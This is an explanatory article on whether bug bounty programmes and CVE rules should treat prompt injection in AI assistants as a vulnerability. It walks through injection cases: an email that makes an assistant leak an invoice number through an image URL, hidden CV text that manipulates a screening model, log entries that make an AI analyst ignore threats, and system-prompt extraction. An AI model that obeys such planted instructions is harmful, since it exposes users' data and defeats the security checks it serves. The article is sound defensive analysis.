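# Vulnerability, Technique or Delivery Mechanism: How Bug Bounties Classify Prompt Injection and Other AI Flaws

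## What security researchers mean by vulnerability, weakness and technique

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company or other organisation to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in its products. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s. Programmes that cover AI products now also receive reports of prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. An attacker might put such text in an email and wait for the recipient's AI assistant to process it. Researchers, vendors and bounty programmes disagree over whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability or only a way for an attacker to reach one. Their answers affect which reports earn money, which flaws vendors repair and what the public learns.

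Most of the terms in this disagreement are older than language models. Security researchers use "vulnerability", "weakness", "technique" and "root cause" to mean different things, and the disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

### Vulnerabilities and weaknesses

The usual definitions come from two public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual vulnerabilities, each with its own number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists kinds of flaw, or weaknesses. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, gives SQL injection as an example in its glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. A website has this weakness when it pastes whatever a visitor typed into a database command, which lets a visitor type database code and have the database run it. The general weakness is CWE-89, while an instance of it in a particular product's login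 page is a vulnerability, which receives a CVE number once it is publicly known.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can ...", causing harm to confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". According to the *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CWE, a security policy is the set of valid behaviours for a product, and it generally exists only in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Some implicit policies are obvious, such as the rule that strangers may not read a customer's inbox. For less obvious behaviour, two competent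 people can disagree about whether anything went wrong.

The organisations that assign CVE numbers, which include software suppliers, research groups and bounty platforms, apply further rules. They should not count behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, reducing availability for others or breaching policy in some other way. They should also not count the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" defence, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. For example, a spam filter is not vulnerable just because it misses a message. The organisations may not base their decision solely on the type of technology, including AI. If the supplier finds that a vulnerability exists, the other organisations should agree. No such rule applies when the supplier finds none, and the person who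 requested the number can dispute that finding.

The CVE Program accepts that these rules leave a good deal to judgement. An assigning organisation that cannot decide, after a good-faith effort, whether an issue is a vulnerability should assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. New types of vulnerability can also arise, and the programme gives the example of changed attitudes to sending data unencrypted, which was once normal practice.

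A weakness is more general than a vulnerability. MITRE defines it as a condition in a component that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". The wording is cautious because a weakness can remain harmless for years. For example, a program can safely paste text into database commands as long as the text comes from a fixed menu.

Other organisations define weakness differently. NIST, the American standards institute, collects several definitions in its glossary entry *weakness*, from "poor coding practices" to any defect that may lead to undesirable behaviour. In the CWE CAPEC Board's *Re: Glossary* thread (May 2022), Jeremy West passed on the definition that the software company Red Hat had adopted, in which a weakness is a missing safeguard that raises the threat but does not meet the exploitability criteria for a vulnerability. This conflicts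 with MITRE's usage, in which a vulnerability is an instance of a weakness. An exploitable login page contains a weakness in MITRE's sense, but in Red Hat's sense it has a vulnerability instead. Anyone who calls prompt injection "a weakness, not a vulnerability" may therefore mean that it is a general kind of flaw found in many products, or that it is a flaw nobody can yet exploit.

The root cause is the flaw whose repair stops the attack however the attacker rewords or reroutes it. Finding it takes some care because one flaw can lead to another. In MITRE's example, a program calculates how much memory to reserve, but the result is too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small number (an integer overflow). The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it (a buffer overflow). MITRE calls the integer overflow the primary weakness, or root cause, and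 the buffer overflow the resultant one. Under the CVE rules, the two count as a single vulnerability if the buffer overflows only when the integer does. The working test for separate vulnerabilities is whether they are "independently fixable", which HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, explains as meaning that one flaw can be fixed without regard to other bugs.

### A phishing email, part by part

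Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open, click or reveal something. For example, a phishing email might have a PDF attached that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it.

Such a flaw came to light in Adobe's Acrobat Reader in spring 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months* (2026), security researcher Haifei Li analysed a PDF submitted on 26 March to EXPMON, a detection system he helped create. When a user opened the file, it ran disguised JavaScript that sent the computer's language settings, the version of Reader and other details to a server the attacker controlled. The script could also fetch and run further exploits from that server. A variant of the file had reached a public scanning service in November 2025. Adobe (2026) released an update for the flaw, CVE-2026-34621, on 11 April. Our example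 assumes that the file arrives by email, which is realistic because TechRadar's *Adobe Reader users beware* warned of unsolicited documents arriving by email and social channels.

The email is the delivery mechanism, the route by which the attack reaches the flaw. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists countermeasures such as scanning attachments, blocking unusual file types, checking that the sender's domain is genuine and training staff. These all help, but they leave Reader's code unchanged, and an attacker whose emails are blocked can put the same PDF on a website.

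A technique is a method an attacker uses, described independently of any one product. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes techniques as the "how" of an attack, the action an adversary takes to achieve a goal. Sending a malicious attachment is one technique in MITRE's catalogue. Another, listed as *Exploitation for Client Execution* (2018), is getting a desktop program to run the attacker's code. That entry gives CVE numbers beside the groups that used the technique. For APT12 alone, it lists two vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office and four in Adobe's Reader and Flash. Vendors can patch all six, but attackers can still use the technique with the next vulnerability. No vendor can ship a fix for the technique itself, though defenders can make it less rewarding by isolating programs from the rest of the computer or by installing updates promptly.

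The vulnerability is the flaw in Reader. TechRadar's *Adobe issues emergency security patch* identifies the weakness as improperly controlled modification of object prototype attributes. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their properties from a shared template called a prototype. A program with this weakness lets an outsider alter the prototype, which changes the behaviour of the objects that inherit from it. Other products can contain the same weakness, and each maker has to find and repair it separately.

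| Part of the attack | Term | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The email that carries the PDF | Delivery mechanism | Mail administrators can filter it; recipients can decline to open the file |
| Making a desktop program run hostile code | Technique | Defenders can hinder it; nobody can patch it |
| The flaw in Reader, CVE-2026-34621 | Vulnerability, and root cause of this attack | Adobe repairs it; users install the update |
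| Poor control over changes to object prototypes | Weakness | Every developer, each in their own code |

The defenses available before the update show why root cause matters in practice. Li advised defenders to block the attacker's two servers or, better, all web traffic containing a text string found in the exploit's requests, Help Net Security reported. Both measures relied on incidental features of one campaign, and an attacker can rent another server in an afternoon. Adobe said updating was the only way to fix the problem, according to TechRadar. The update works regardless of what text the PDF contains or who sends it.

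### How a bounty programme handles a report

An organisation starts a programme by publishing a policy. The policy defines the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw for which the organisation accepts or rewards reports. It also describes the testing the organisation permits and usually gives a range of payments. Many organisations hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive the reports.

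A researcher who finds a suspected flaw submits a report with the steps to reproduce it, evidence that it works and an account of what an attacker would gain. The vendor or platform then triages the report, which means making a first assessment of whether it is valid, new and serious. The person doing triage repeats the steps, checks that the flaw is in scope, searches earlier reports for the same flaw and proposes a severity rating. If the report is accepted, the vendor's engineers look for the root cause and fix it. Payment normally rises with severity. Some programmes pay once they have confirmed the flaw, and others only after fixing it. Most programmes ask for coordinated disclosure, under which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after the vendor has had time to fix the flaw.

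Normally only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Later reports are duplicates and earn nothing, even if the researcher worked for weeks without knowing of the earlier one. The programme is paying for information, and a second report of a known flaw rarely adds much. If every report earned the full reward, a finder could also pass the details to friends and multiply the payment. The rule is hard on honest researchers, who cannot see the queue of open reports. It also makes payment depend on what counts as the same flaw. If two people send Adobe differently written PDFs and one repair stops both, the PDFs exploit the same vulnerability and the second report is a duplicate.

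A programme's scope is a commercial decision and need not match the CVE definition. For example, vendors exclude real vulnerabilities in products they are about to retire. They can also pay for things few people would call vulnerabilities. Joseph Thacker, a bounty hunter and former AI engineer who wrote a guide to attacking AI applications, notes that some programmes specifically request tricks for making a model break its content rules, while most refuse them. A programme's decision to reject a report therefore does not settle whether the report describes a vulnerability.

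### Self-XSS and open redirects

Bug bounty programmes had trouble drawing this line well before language models. They often refuse reports of self-XSS and open redirects, which raise much the same questions as prompt injection.

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, lets an attacker run a script in another person's browser as though the website had supplied it. The script can read what the victim sees on the site and act in the victim's name. Bug bounty programmes regularly pay for reports of it. In self-XSS, however, the script runs only for the person who entered it, so victims must enter it themselves. An attacker might persuade them to paste code into the browser's developer console by promising a hidden feature. Or the script might run from a settings field that only the account's owner can see.

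Programmes usually refuse such reports on the ground that the attacker crosses no security boundary, meaning a separation the vendor undertakes to defend, such as the one between two users' data. Account holders can already do as they like inside their own accounts, and the attacker tricks them into using that access. This argument is convincing for the console, which browsers provide on purpose and where the website has no code to correct. It is weaker for the settings field, because a field that runs scripts contains the same coding mistake as any other XSS. If the site also accepts forged requests, a page elsewhere on the web can make a visitor's browser change that visitor's settings. The attacker can then reach the same flawed field and plant the script without the victim's help, and a programme that turned down the first report would normally pay for the combination.

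An open redirect is a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains. Many sites use redirects to return people to the page they were on before login. If a bank's site does not check the destination, an attacker can write a link that begins with the bank's genuine domain but leads to a counterfeit login page. Programmes that refuse these reports argue that the attacker has gained no access to anything, and that a victim who ignores the address bar on arrival would probably have fallen for a cruder link too. But the mistake is real, is usually easy to fix with a list of permitted destinations, and has its own CWE entry, CWE-601.

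Attackers mostly use open redirects as part of other attacks. Some login systems let people sign in to one site with an account from another, and the identity provider sends a secret token to an address it has approved in advance. If that address is an open redirect, it can forward the token to an attacker, who then takes over the account. Researchers therefore often wait to report an open redirect until they find something to combine it with.

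The CVE definition does not settle either case by itself. Whether a bare redirect violates a security policy depends on whether the site has promised, at least implicitly, to send visitors only to places it has chosen. A vendor can reasonably say it never made that promise, and a researcher can just as reasonably answer that the bank's customers believe it did.

### One sequence of tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. In a typical application, the text comes from several places. The developer writes a system prompt, normally hidden from users, that describes the model's job and limits. The user types a request. The application may then fetch outside content, such as web pages, emails or company documents that match the request. Software joins all of this into one sequence, with markers, which are also tokens, to show where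 each part begins. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, appends one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Model developers train their systems to put the application developer's instructions before the user's and to treat fetched text as data. This training makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in a web page, but does not rule it out. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who contributes to the security non-profit OWASP. Fogel explained that models process their input as a single token sequence and that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content. Databases have such a mechanism in the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input separately so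 that the database does not run the input as a command. A programmer who forgets to use one has made an avoidable mistake, but it is harder to say that of a developer whose model has no separate channel for untrusted input.

Direct prompt injection is text typed by the person using the system, such as a request to ignore the system prompt and print it out. Indirect prompt injection is text in content that the system processes for the user, such as an email, a web page or an image. In the indirect case, the attacker and the user are different people, and the user may never see the text.

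Thacker defines prompt injection much more broadly, as occurring whenever untrusted data enters an AI system. By that definition, any chatbot with an open text box is exposed to it, and the term describes a condition of the product more than an attack. The narrower definition, which requires the model to follow the attacker's instructions, is more useful for judging a report because a second person can try to reproduce that behavior.

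A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content its developer has trained or told it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Jailbreaking and injection overlap, and Thacker notes that people love debating the boundary. They differ in the attacker's aim, since a jailbreak gets around a rule about content, usually for the benefit of the person typing, whereas an injection substitutes one party's instructions for another's. According to Thacker, most bounty programmes reject jailbreaks because fixing them is usually another company's responsibility. Most AI applications run on a model from a different company, which is the one that can retrain it.

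An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending email or fetching web pages. These tools make a successful injection more serious. It used to produce a bad answer, Fogel said in the talk that Poireault covered, but it can now set off a chain of real actions. The sink is the feature through which the injected instructions take effect.

Automatic image loading is a common sink, and Thacker describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one email contains instructions for the model to find her latest invoice number and put it in the web address of an image. The model includes the image in its summary. When the application tries to display the image, it requests that address from the attacker's server, which sends the attacker the invoice number without the user clicking anything. The email is a delivery mechanism,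 as it was for the PDF, but no single part of the assistant corresponds neatly to the flaw in Reader. Even if the developer stopped the application from loading images from unknown servers, the model would still follow instructions from strangers. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is a vulnerability in some cases and a delivery mechanism in others, while many of his colleagues insist on a single description.

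## The arguments over whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (24 November 2025) that in around 95% of cases the actual vulnerability is what an application lets its model do with injected instructions. Daniel Miessler, a friend in the security field who had been debating the point with him, published a reply the next day. Together, the two posts cover most of the serious arguments on either side.

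### Thacker's case

Thacker used to treat prompt injection as a stand-alone bug that developers could fix. He now places the vulnerability in the application's features and regards the injection as the means of reaching it, because the features are what developers can fix. An assistant that answers questions about a user's email has to read messages from strangers, and nobody can reliably stop the model from following instructions in them. In Thacker's three examples, an injected email leaks the same private data through an image, an outgoing email or a web request, and each leak has its own fix. If the assistant has to ask before it sends any email, for example, the user can stop that leak even when the model follows the injected instructions.

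Thacker contrasts these repairs with the line many developers add to the system prompt to counter prompt injection, which tells the model to ignore instructions in the content it reads. He thinks developers should add the line, but attackers can usually get past it with different wording, and the developer then has to write another. Blocking images from unknown servers works however the email is worded.

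Controls of this kind can fail too. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, described a failure in Google's chatbot Bard in an interview about fourteen months later, RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Google had told browsers to load Bard's images only from its own domains. But a Google feature called Apps Script let people host code on one of those domains, and a researcher showed that an attacker could use it to send out stolen data. In the talk that Poireault reported, Ariel Fogel said that lists of approved commands had even made the attacker's job easier in some attacks, because the commands the agent needed were already on them. Still, Google could close the gap in Bard without waiting for a better model, which is Thacker's point.

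The 95% is Thacker's own estimate, and he gives no count of reports to support it. He is also a bounty hunter, and hunters look for flaws they can demonstrate and get paid for. Stolen data is easier to demonstrate than a subtly bad decision, so leaks may be more common in his experience than in a survey of all AI products.

Thacker makes an exception for cases where the bad decision is itself the harm. His example is an AI analyst that reads a company's security logs and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Intruders can often insert text into a log, for instance by trying to log in under a made-up username. If that text causes the model to ignore a real threat, the attack has already succeeded. Blocking images or requiring approval for outgoing email would not help, and Thacker says no architectural control can prevent these missed alarms. He says the only solution would be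 for a human to review every alert, which would defeat the purpose of the product. (The human would have to review the logs themselves, since a threat that the model ignores raises no alert.) The developer can improve the system prompt, filter the input and use a better-trained model, but must then accept the remaining risk. Thacker says prompt injection should probably count as a vulnerability on its own in such cases.

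The exception may be larger than 5%. Thacker extends it to any application in which an AI makes critical decisions from user input alone, without oversight. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave an example in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He described a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. Willison told RedMonk about a shopping assistant that compares tents, one of them from a website with hidden text asking the assistant to rank it first. The attacker doesn't need to exploit any other feature in either case. Companies that use models to sort, rank or screen things have many such systems, though the harm from a badly ranked tent is small.

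The exception also makes Thacker's position look odd, because the model makes the same mistake in the email assistant and the log analyst when it treats a stranger's text as an instruction. Thacker calls the injection a delivery mechanism in the email assistant and a vulnerability in the log analyst because only the email assistant has another component that its developer can fix. That rule is sensible for deciding what to ask a developer to change, but it is less convincing as an account of where the flaw is, since adding an approval button to the email assistant doesn't change how the model reads email.

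### Miessler's reply

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) argues that it is, but first presents the best case he can for the opposing view. In his analogy, someone sends poisoned water into a garden through a hose. The poison is the attack, the plants' susceptibility to poison is the vulnerability, and the hose, which represents prompt injection, is the delivery mechanism. Miessler finds this argument compelling but thinks it leaves out part of the risk.

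Miessler's own analogy is the Pope, who has to walk into crowds and come close to thousands of people. An attacker might use poison, a gun or his fists, and the Pope's frailty might itself be a vulnerability. But anyone responsible for the Pope's safety would also count the closeness as a vulnerability, even after deciding that the job requires it. An application built on a language model similarly has to accept human language, which can contain harmful commands. Miessler argues that this is still a vulnerability even if the developer has to live with it.

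A critic could answer that closeness to crowds is only "operational exposure", and that the vulnerability would be poor screening or a lack of bulletproof glass. Miessler replies that the choice of word affects which solutions people consider. The Pope's guards may think of using a hologram or a body double if they call closeness a vulnerability, but they stop looking if they call it inherent to the role. Likewise, developers who say that models simply have to accept text may never look for new designs. Miessler suggests two possible designs, signing instructions (presumably so that a system could verify who issued them) and separating instructions from data in hardware.

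While testing the argument with an AI assistant, Miessler met the objection that the Pope could in theory avoid crowds, whereas a language model cannot avoid language. He thinks the Pope should be compared with the application rather than the model, because the application has a goal and might reach it by some other design. In his view, the model has no goals of its own and is a component, like the Pope's body. This is a good answer, but it brings him closer to Thacker than he acknowledges. If the flaw lies in an application's reliance on a component that cannot tell instructions from data, the application's developer chose that reliance and can limit it.

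The Pope analogy is most effective against the idea that a risk stops being a vulnerability once somebody accepts it. It does less to show that prompt injection is a vulnerability in the sense used by bounty programmes and the CVE catalogue, which requires a flaw in a particular product. Risk managers can call any condition that makes harm more likely a vulnerability, so a papal visit can fit their definition without involving a product flaw.

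Miessler claims that the word "inherent" stops people looking for better designs, but he offers no evidence for this. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", yet most of his article is about designing systems that stay safe when the model gets confused. Thacker also thinks injection may be unavoidable, and for that reason he tells developers to concentrate on architecture. The word may still influence where people look. Thacker and David C mostly want changes around the model, while Miessler's examples would change how instructions reach it. Most application developers probably couldn't do that kind of work. Miessler reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him earlier in 2025 that a solution would need a fundamental advance in computer science.

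### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Miessler's stronger argument compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which he writes that everyone calls a vulnerability, not just an attack vector. SQL injection arises because a database cannot distinguish the structure of a query from user-supplied data. Prompt injection arises because a model cannot distinguish the developer's instructions from text supplied by someone else. Since both flaws confuse commands with data, he argues, prompt injection should also be called a vulnerability.

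People have made this comparison since the attack was first named. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), one of the first teams to study the attack called it "command injection", and Willison independently introduced the name "prompt injection" shortly afterwards. Both had in mind a program that joins trusted instructions to untrusted input and fails to keep them apart.

A small example shows how the older attack works and how developers stopped it. Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A careless programmer has the site build its database query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, so that a visitor who types Smith produces this:

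`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks tell the database where the name begins and ends. An attacker therefore types a quotation mark of his own, followed by some database code: `' OR '1'='1`. The query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

The database now looks for customers whose name is blank or for whom one equals one. The second condition is always true, so the database returns the whole customer list.

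With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command first and leaves a gap for the name:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`

The database's parser, which works out the grammar of a command, reads this and settles its structure, with one table to search and one condition to check. The database receives what the visitor typed only after that, and it puts the text in the gap as a value. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for a customer whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. It does not need to recognise the text as an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise notes that better detection of malicious queries was not what solved SQL injection.

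SQL has a formal grammar that determines whether a piece of text is part of the command or a value, but a language model has no parser that could separate instructions from data. It has only a single sequence of tokens, and in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". He describes the markers and training that developers use to set data apart as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not make. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites measurements in which current models did not maintain a usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

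Even a separate channel for data might not be enough to prevent prompt injection, because a model has to understand the data to be useful. A customer's name doesn't affect the structure of a database query, but an email's content has to affect its summary. A database also never has to decide whether someone wanted it to run a customer's name as a command, whereas users sometimes do want a model to obey the text it reads, as when they ask an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that the same instruction can be an injection in one context and a legitimate request in another, depending on what the user intends and what the system's policies allow.

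David C calls the comparison dangerous because of these differences. SQL injection became public in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. Security staff who remember this may expect prompt injection to end the same way, and may buy products that claim to stop it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate it as they did SQL injection. The NCSC itself had said two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

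This doesn't refute Miessler, who concedes in a note to his post that prompt injection is much worse than SQL injection because ordinary language has no equivalent of a parameterised query. He and David C agree on the mechanism, the lack of a fix and the word "vulnerability". Despite its title, David C's article calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability several times, so it doesn't support the view that prompt injection isn't one. The comparison with SQL injection is sound as a description of the kind of mistake involved, but misleading about the fix.

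David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an old term for a component that has more privileges than the attacker and is tricked into using them for the attacker's benefit. For example, a stranger who cannot send email from the user's account can ask the assistant to do it. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but cannot fully repair a language model, so David C recommends limiting what the model can do when it reads text from people the user has no reason to trust. He likes a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, under which a model has only a party's privileges while it processes information from that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could.

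The deputy comparison also explains why the damage varies so much between products. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) contrasts SQL injection, whose effects usually stay within the database, with prompt injection, whose effects depend on the application's privileges and tools. The difference is one of degree, since David C notes that SQL injection can also let an attacker run code as the database server. Still, the contrast favours Thacker on a practical matter, because a developer will learn more about how bad an injection could be from the list of the assistant's tools than from the text of the attack.

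OWASP currently calls prompt injection a vulnerability, as Miessler does, but recommends the repairs that Thacker favours. The latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks published in August, puts prompt injection first (OWASP, 2026). According to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells testing of AI systems, OWASP defines a prompt-injection vulnerability as input altering a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Respan also reports OWASP's view that prevention is structurally hard, because models make no architectural distinction between instructions and data and there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP's main advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to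 restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

The list also has separate entries for the flaws that Thacker considers the real ones. Excessive Agency, in third place, covers models with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. Improper Output Handling, in tenth, covers applications that pass a model's output to another component without checking it. An assistant that emails private data to a stranger could appear under both Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency.

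This overlap may affect the ranking. OWASP gave three quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and a quarter to a collection of 6,639 classified incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. That may be right, but a count of incidents cannot confirm it. Some of the missing injections could also be recorded under other headings, such as the disclosure of sensitive information, because whoever recorded them classified the result rather than the method.

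### Calling it a weakness

Some people try to avoid the argument by calling prompt injection a weakness, not a vulnerability. In one sense they are right. MITRE's public list of weaknesses has an entry, *CWE-1427*, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and MITRE D3FEND's entry of the same title gives "prompt injection" as a synonym. MITRE describes the weaknesses on its list as ones "that can become vulnerabilities".

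The same list contains SQL injection, though, as CWE-89. Miessler is wrong to cite that number as proof that the industry classifies SQL injection as a vulnerability, because every CWE number denotes a weakness. He is still right to demand consistency. Anyone who argues from CWE-1427 that prompt injection is only a weakness has to say the same of SQL injection, for which bounty programmes have paid for years. The distinction between a general flaw and its exploitable instances applies to both kinds of injection.

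Public records already treat prompt injection this way. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerability records that cite CWE-1427. One of them, in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, concerns GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion thread closed to outsiders. Each range of affected versions in the record ends at a particular release, which implies that GitLab fixed something in its own product, though it is very unlikely to have trained the model to ignore every injected instruction.

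A record from November 2026 is harder to judge. In a product called OpsTree REMS, a logged-in user could persuade the chat assistant to reveal its system prompt. The recorded harm is that the attacker learns the assistant's internal instructions, which helps in writing further injections. Some people would call this a vulnerability and others would dismiss it. Everyone can agree that both products contain the weakness and still disagree about whether the one in OpsTree REMS deserves a CVE number.

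Calling prompt injection a "weakness" therefore moves the dispute from the general flaw to its instances. The word can also confuse readers, since some security staff use it for a missing safeguard that nobody can yet exploit, which would be false of GitLab's case. In *Prompt injection is not a vulnerability*, Patil (2026) prefers "design property", arguing that injection follows directly from how language models process information, not from a missing filter or a careless developer. That term describes the model fairly, but it is a less fair description of an email assistant whose developer knew about this property and let the assistant send mail without asking.

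The wording of CWE-1427 puts the fault closer to the application. The entry applies to a product that uses outside data to build prompts, where "the way these prompts are constructed" causes the model to confuse that data with the developer's directives. Willison similarly told RedMonk in 2023 that prompt injection affects the applications people build on language models, not the models directly. But the entry's official advice still reflects the comparison with SQL injection. As reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, the advice is for designers to clean user input so that it contains no "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters". A quotation mark can be dangerous in a database query, but a misleading sentence in an email uses the same letters as an honest one, and there are endless ways to rephrase it, as David C says of filters that look for known attacks.

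### Whether a flaw without a repair is still a vulnerability

People ordinarily call a flaw a vulnerability even if nobody will ever patch it, as with the holes in a router whose maker has gone bankrupt. Yet much of the resistance to calling prompt injection a vulnerability comes from the thought that a vulnerability is something a vendor can patch. The CVE Program's definition doesn't mention repair. Its older *CVE Counting Rules* had assessors look for "a mistake or design oversight in software" that violated the system's security policy, so a design flaw could count as well as a coding error.

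The router differs from a language model in that somebody with the router's source code would know what to change. Willison said in the RedMonk interview that when he finds a prompt injection vulnerability in somebody's application, he cannot tell them how to fix it, and that this made it fundamentally different from the security flaws he was used to. He was uncomfortable about what to do after finding one, but he continued to call it a vulnerability.

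A better argument against calling prompt injection a vulnerability comes from the CVE rule about inherently imperfect defences, such as spam filters. Training a model to ignore instructions in a web page is also an imperfect defence, and a vendor could say that nobody promised it would catch everything. This argument works when the injection makes the model do something harmless, such as answer in the style of a pirate. It fails when the injection exposes a customer's private data, because the vendor did promise, at least implicitly, to keep that data private. A researcher can then also fault the vendor for relying on an imperfect defence to keep that promise.

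Nobody knows how to make a model reliably separate instructions from data, but a developer can nearly always stop a particular attack on a product by removing a capability. Thacker's safest remedy for an agent that leaks data through web requests is to forbid it to make any. David C goes further and says that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. So when a vendor says that a product's exposure to injection cannot be fixed, it usually means that any fix would leave the product not worth having. The vendor may be right, and customers may agree, but that is a judgement about the value of a feature and does not remove the flaw.

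### The questions inside the dispute

Thacker and Miessler disagree less than their titles suggest, because "vulnerability" can mean several things. Someone who asks whether prompt injection is a vulnerability may want to know whether a product has a flaw, which component contains it, whether anyone can fix it, or who should pay for a report of it. The answers can differ for the same product, as they do in Thacker's two main examples.

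| Question | Email assistant that loads images from any server | AI analyst that reads security logs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a flaw? | Yes. A stranger can obtain the user's private data | Yes. An intruder can hide a real threat |
| In which component? | The model obeys the stranger, and the application loads the image | The model obeys the intruder, and the product relies on its judgement alone |
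| Can anyone repair it? | The developer can block the images; the model will still obey strangers | The developer can make the attack harder, or pay people to read the logs |
| Who should pay for a report? | The assistant's vendor, which can act on it | Open to argument |

People disagree even about how to show that a flaw exists. The usual test is to try an attack and see whether the model obeys. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), which examines servers that connect models to outside tools, argues that this test is unstable because the result depends on which models the tester selects. It instead checks whether text controlled by an attacker can reach the model with the instructions in it intact, then applies further conditions about what the text could cause. Without those conditions, the test would find a vulnerability in every assistant that reads email, since attackers can send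 text to all of them.

Miessler treats whether a bounty programme should pay for prompt injection as a separate question from whether it is a vulnerability. In another of his notes, he accepts that many hunters report prompt injection without describing how an attacker could exploit it, and that this causes problems for companies' triage teams. He thinks hunters need to demonstrate a specific attack and its impact in this case. Bounty programmes exist to deal with specific and acute issues, he says, while a company's security engineers and the wider industry have other goals. A programme can therefore be right to reject a bare report of injection while the company's engineers are also right to list injection among their main risks.

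His concession is justified because programmes pay for information the vendor lacks. Vendors already know that chatbots can be open to prompt injection, which OWASP has ranked first in every edition of its Top 10 since 2023, but a vendor may not know that one email can extract a customer's invoice number through an image. It can therefore decline a report that shows only that its chatbot is open to prompt injection, on the grounds that it already knew. It doesn't have to claim that the flaw isn't a vulnerability, which would be hard to defend if somebody exploited the flaw later.

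Vendors and researchers often address different questions when they argue over whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. In January 2026, Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) relayed a BleepingComputer report about a researcher who had sent Microsoft several findings on its Copilot assistant, including a way to upload forbidden file types by first encoding the files as plain text. Microsoft judged the findings out of scope. It said that reports can fall outside its published criteria for several reasons, such as when no security boundary is broken or the effects stay within the finder's own environment. BleepingComputer attributed the dispute to differences in definition and perspective, with researchers calling any real risk a vulnerability and Microsoft requiring a clear breach of a boundary. But both could be right, because Microsoft's reasons mostly concern which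 reports it will handle, while the researcher's complaint was that the upload restriction does not work.

The log analyst is the hardest case for payment because its vendor cannot fully repair the flaw, and a patient hunter could probably produce new wordings for months. Paying for each one would be foolish. But the vendor and its customers badly need to know that an intruder can stop the tool from raising an alert, and a rule that pays only for repairable flaws would give hunters no reason to demonstrate this in the first place. Deciding what to publish is also difficult. In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), Michael Bargury objects to announcing every success.

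Thacker's interest is partly financial. He says the confusion has cost him and his friends money because some programmes treat different bugs as duplicates when the reports share the words "prompt injection". He advises hunters to leave those words out of the title and name what the attacker achieves, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". Miessler could follow this advice and keep his position, since such a title identifies the feature the vendor should examine without settling what to call the injection.

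## Tracing a report to its root cause

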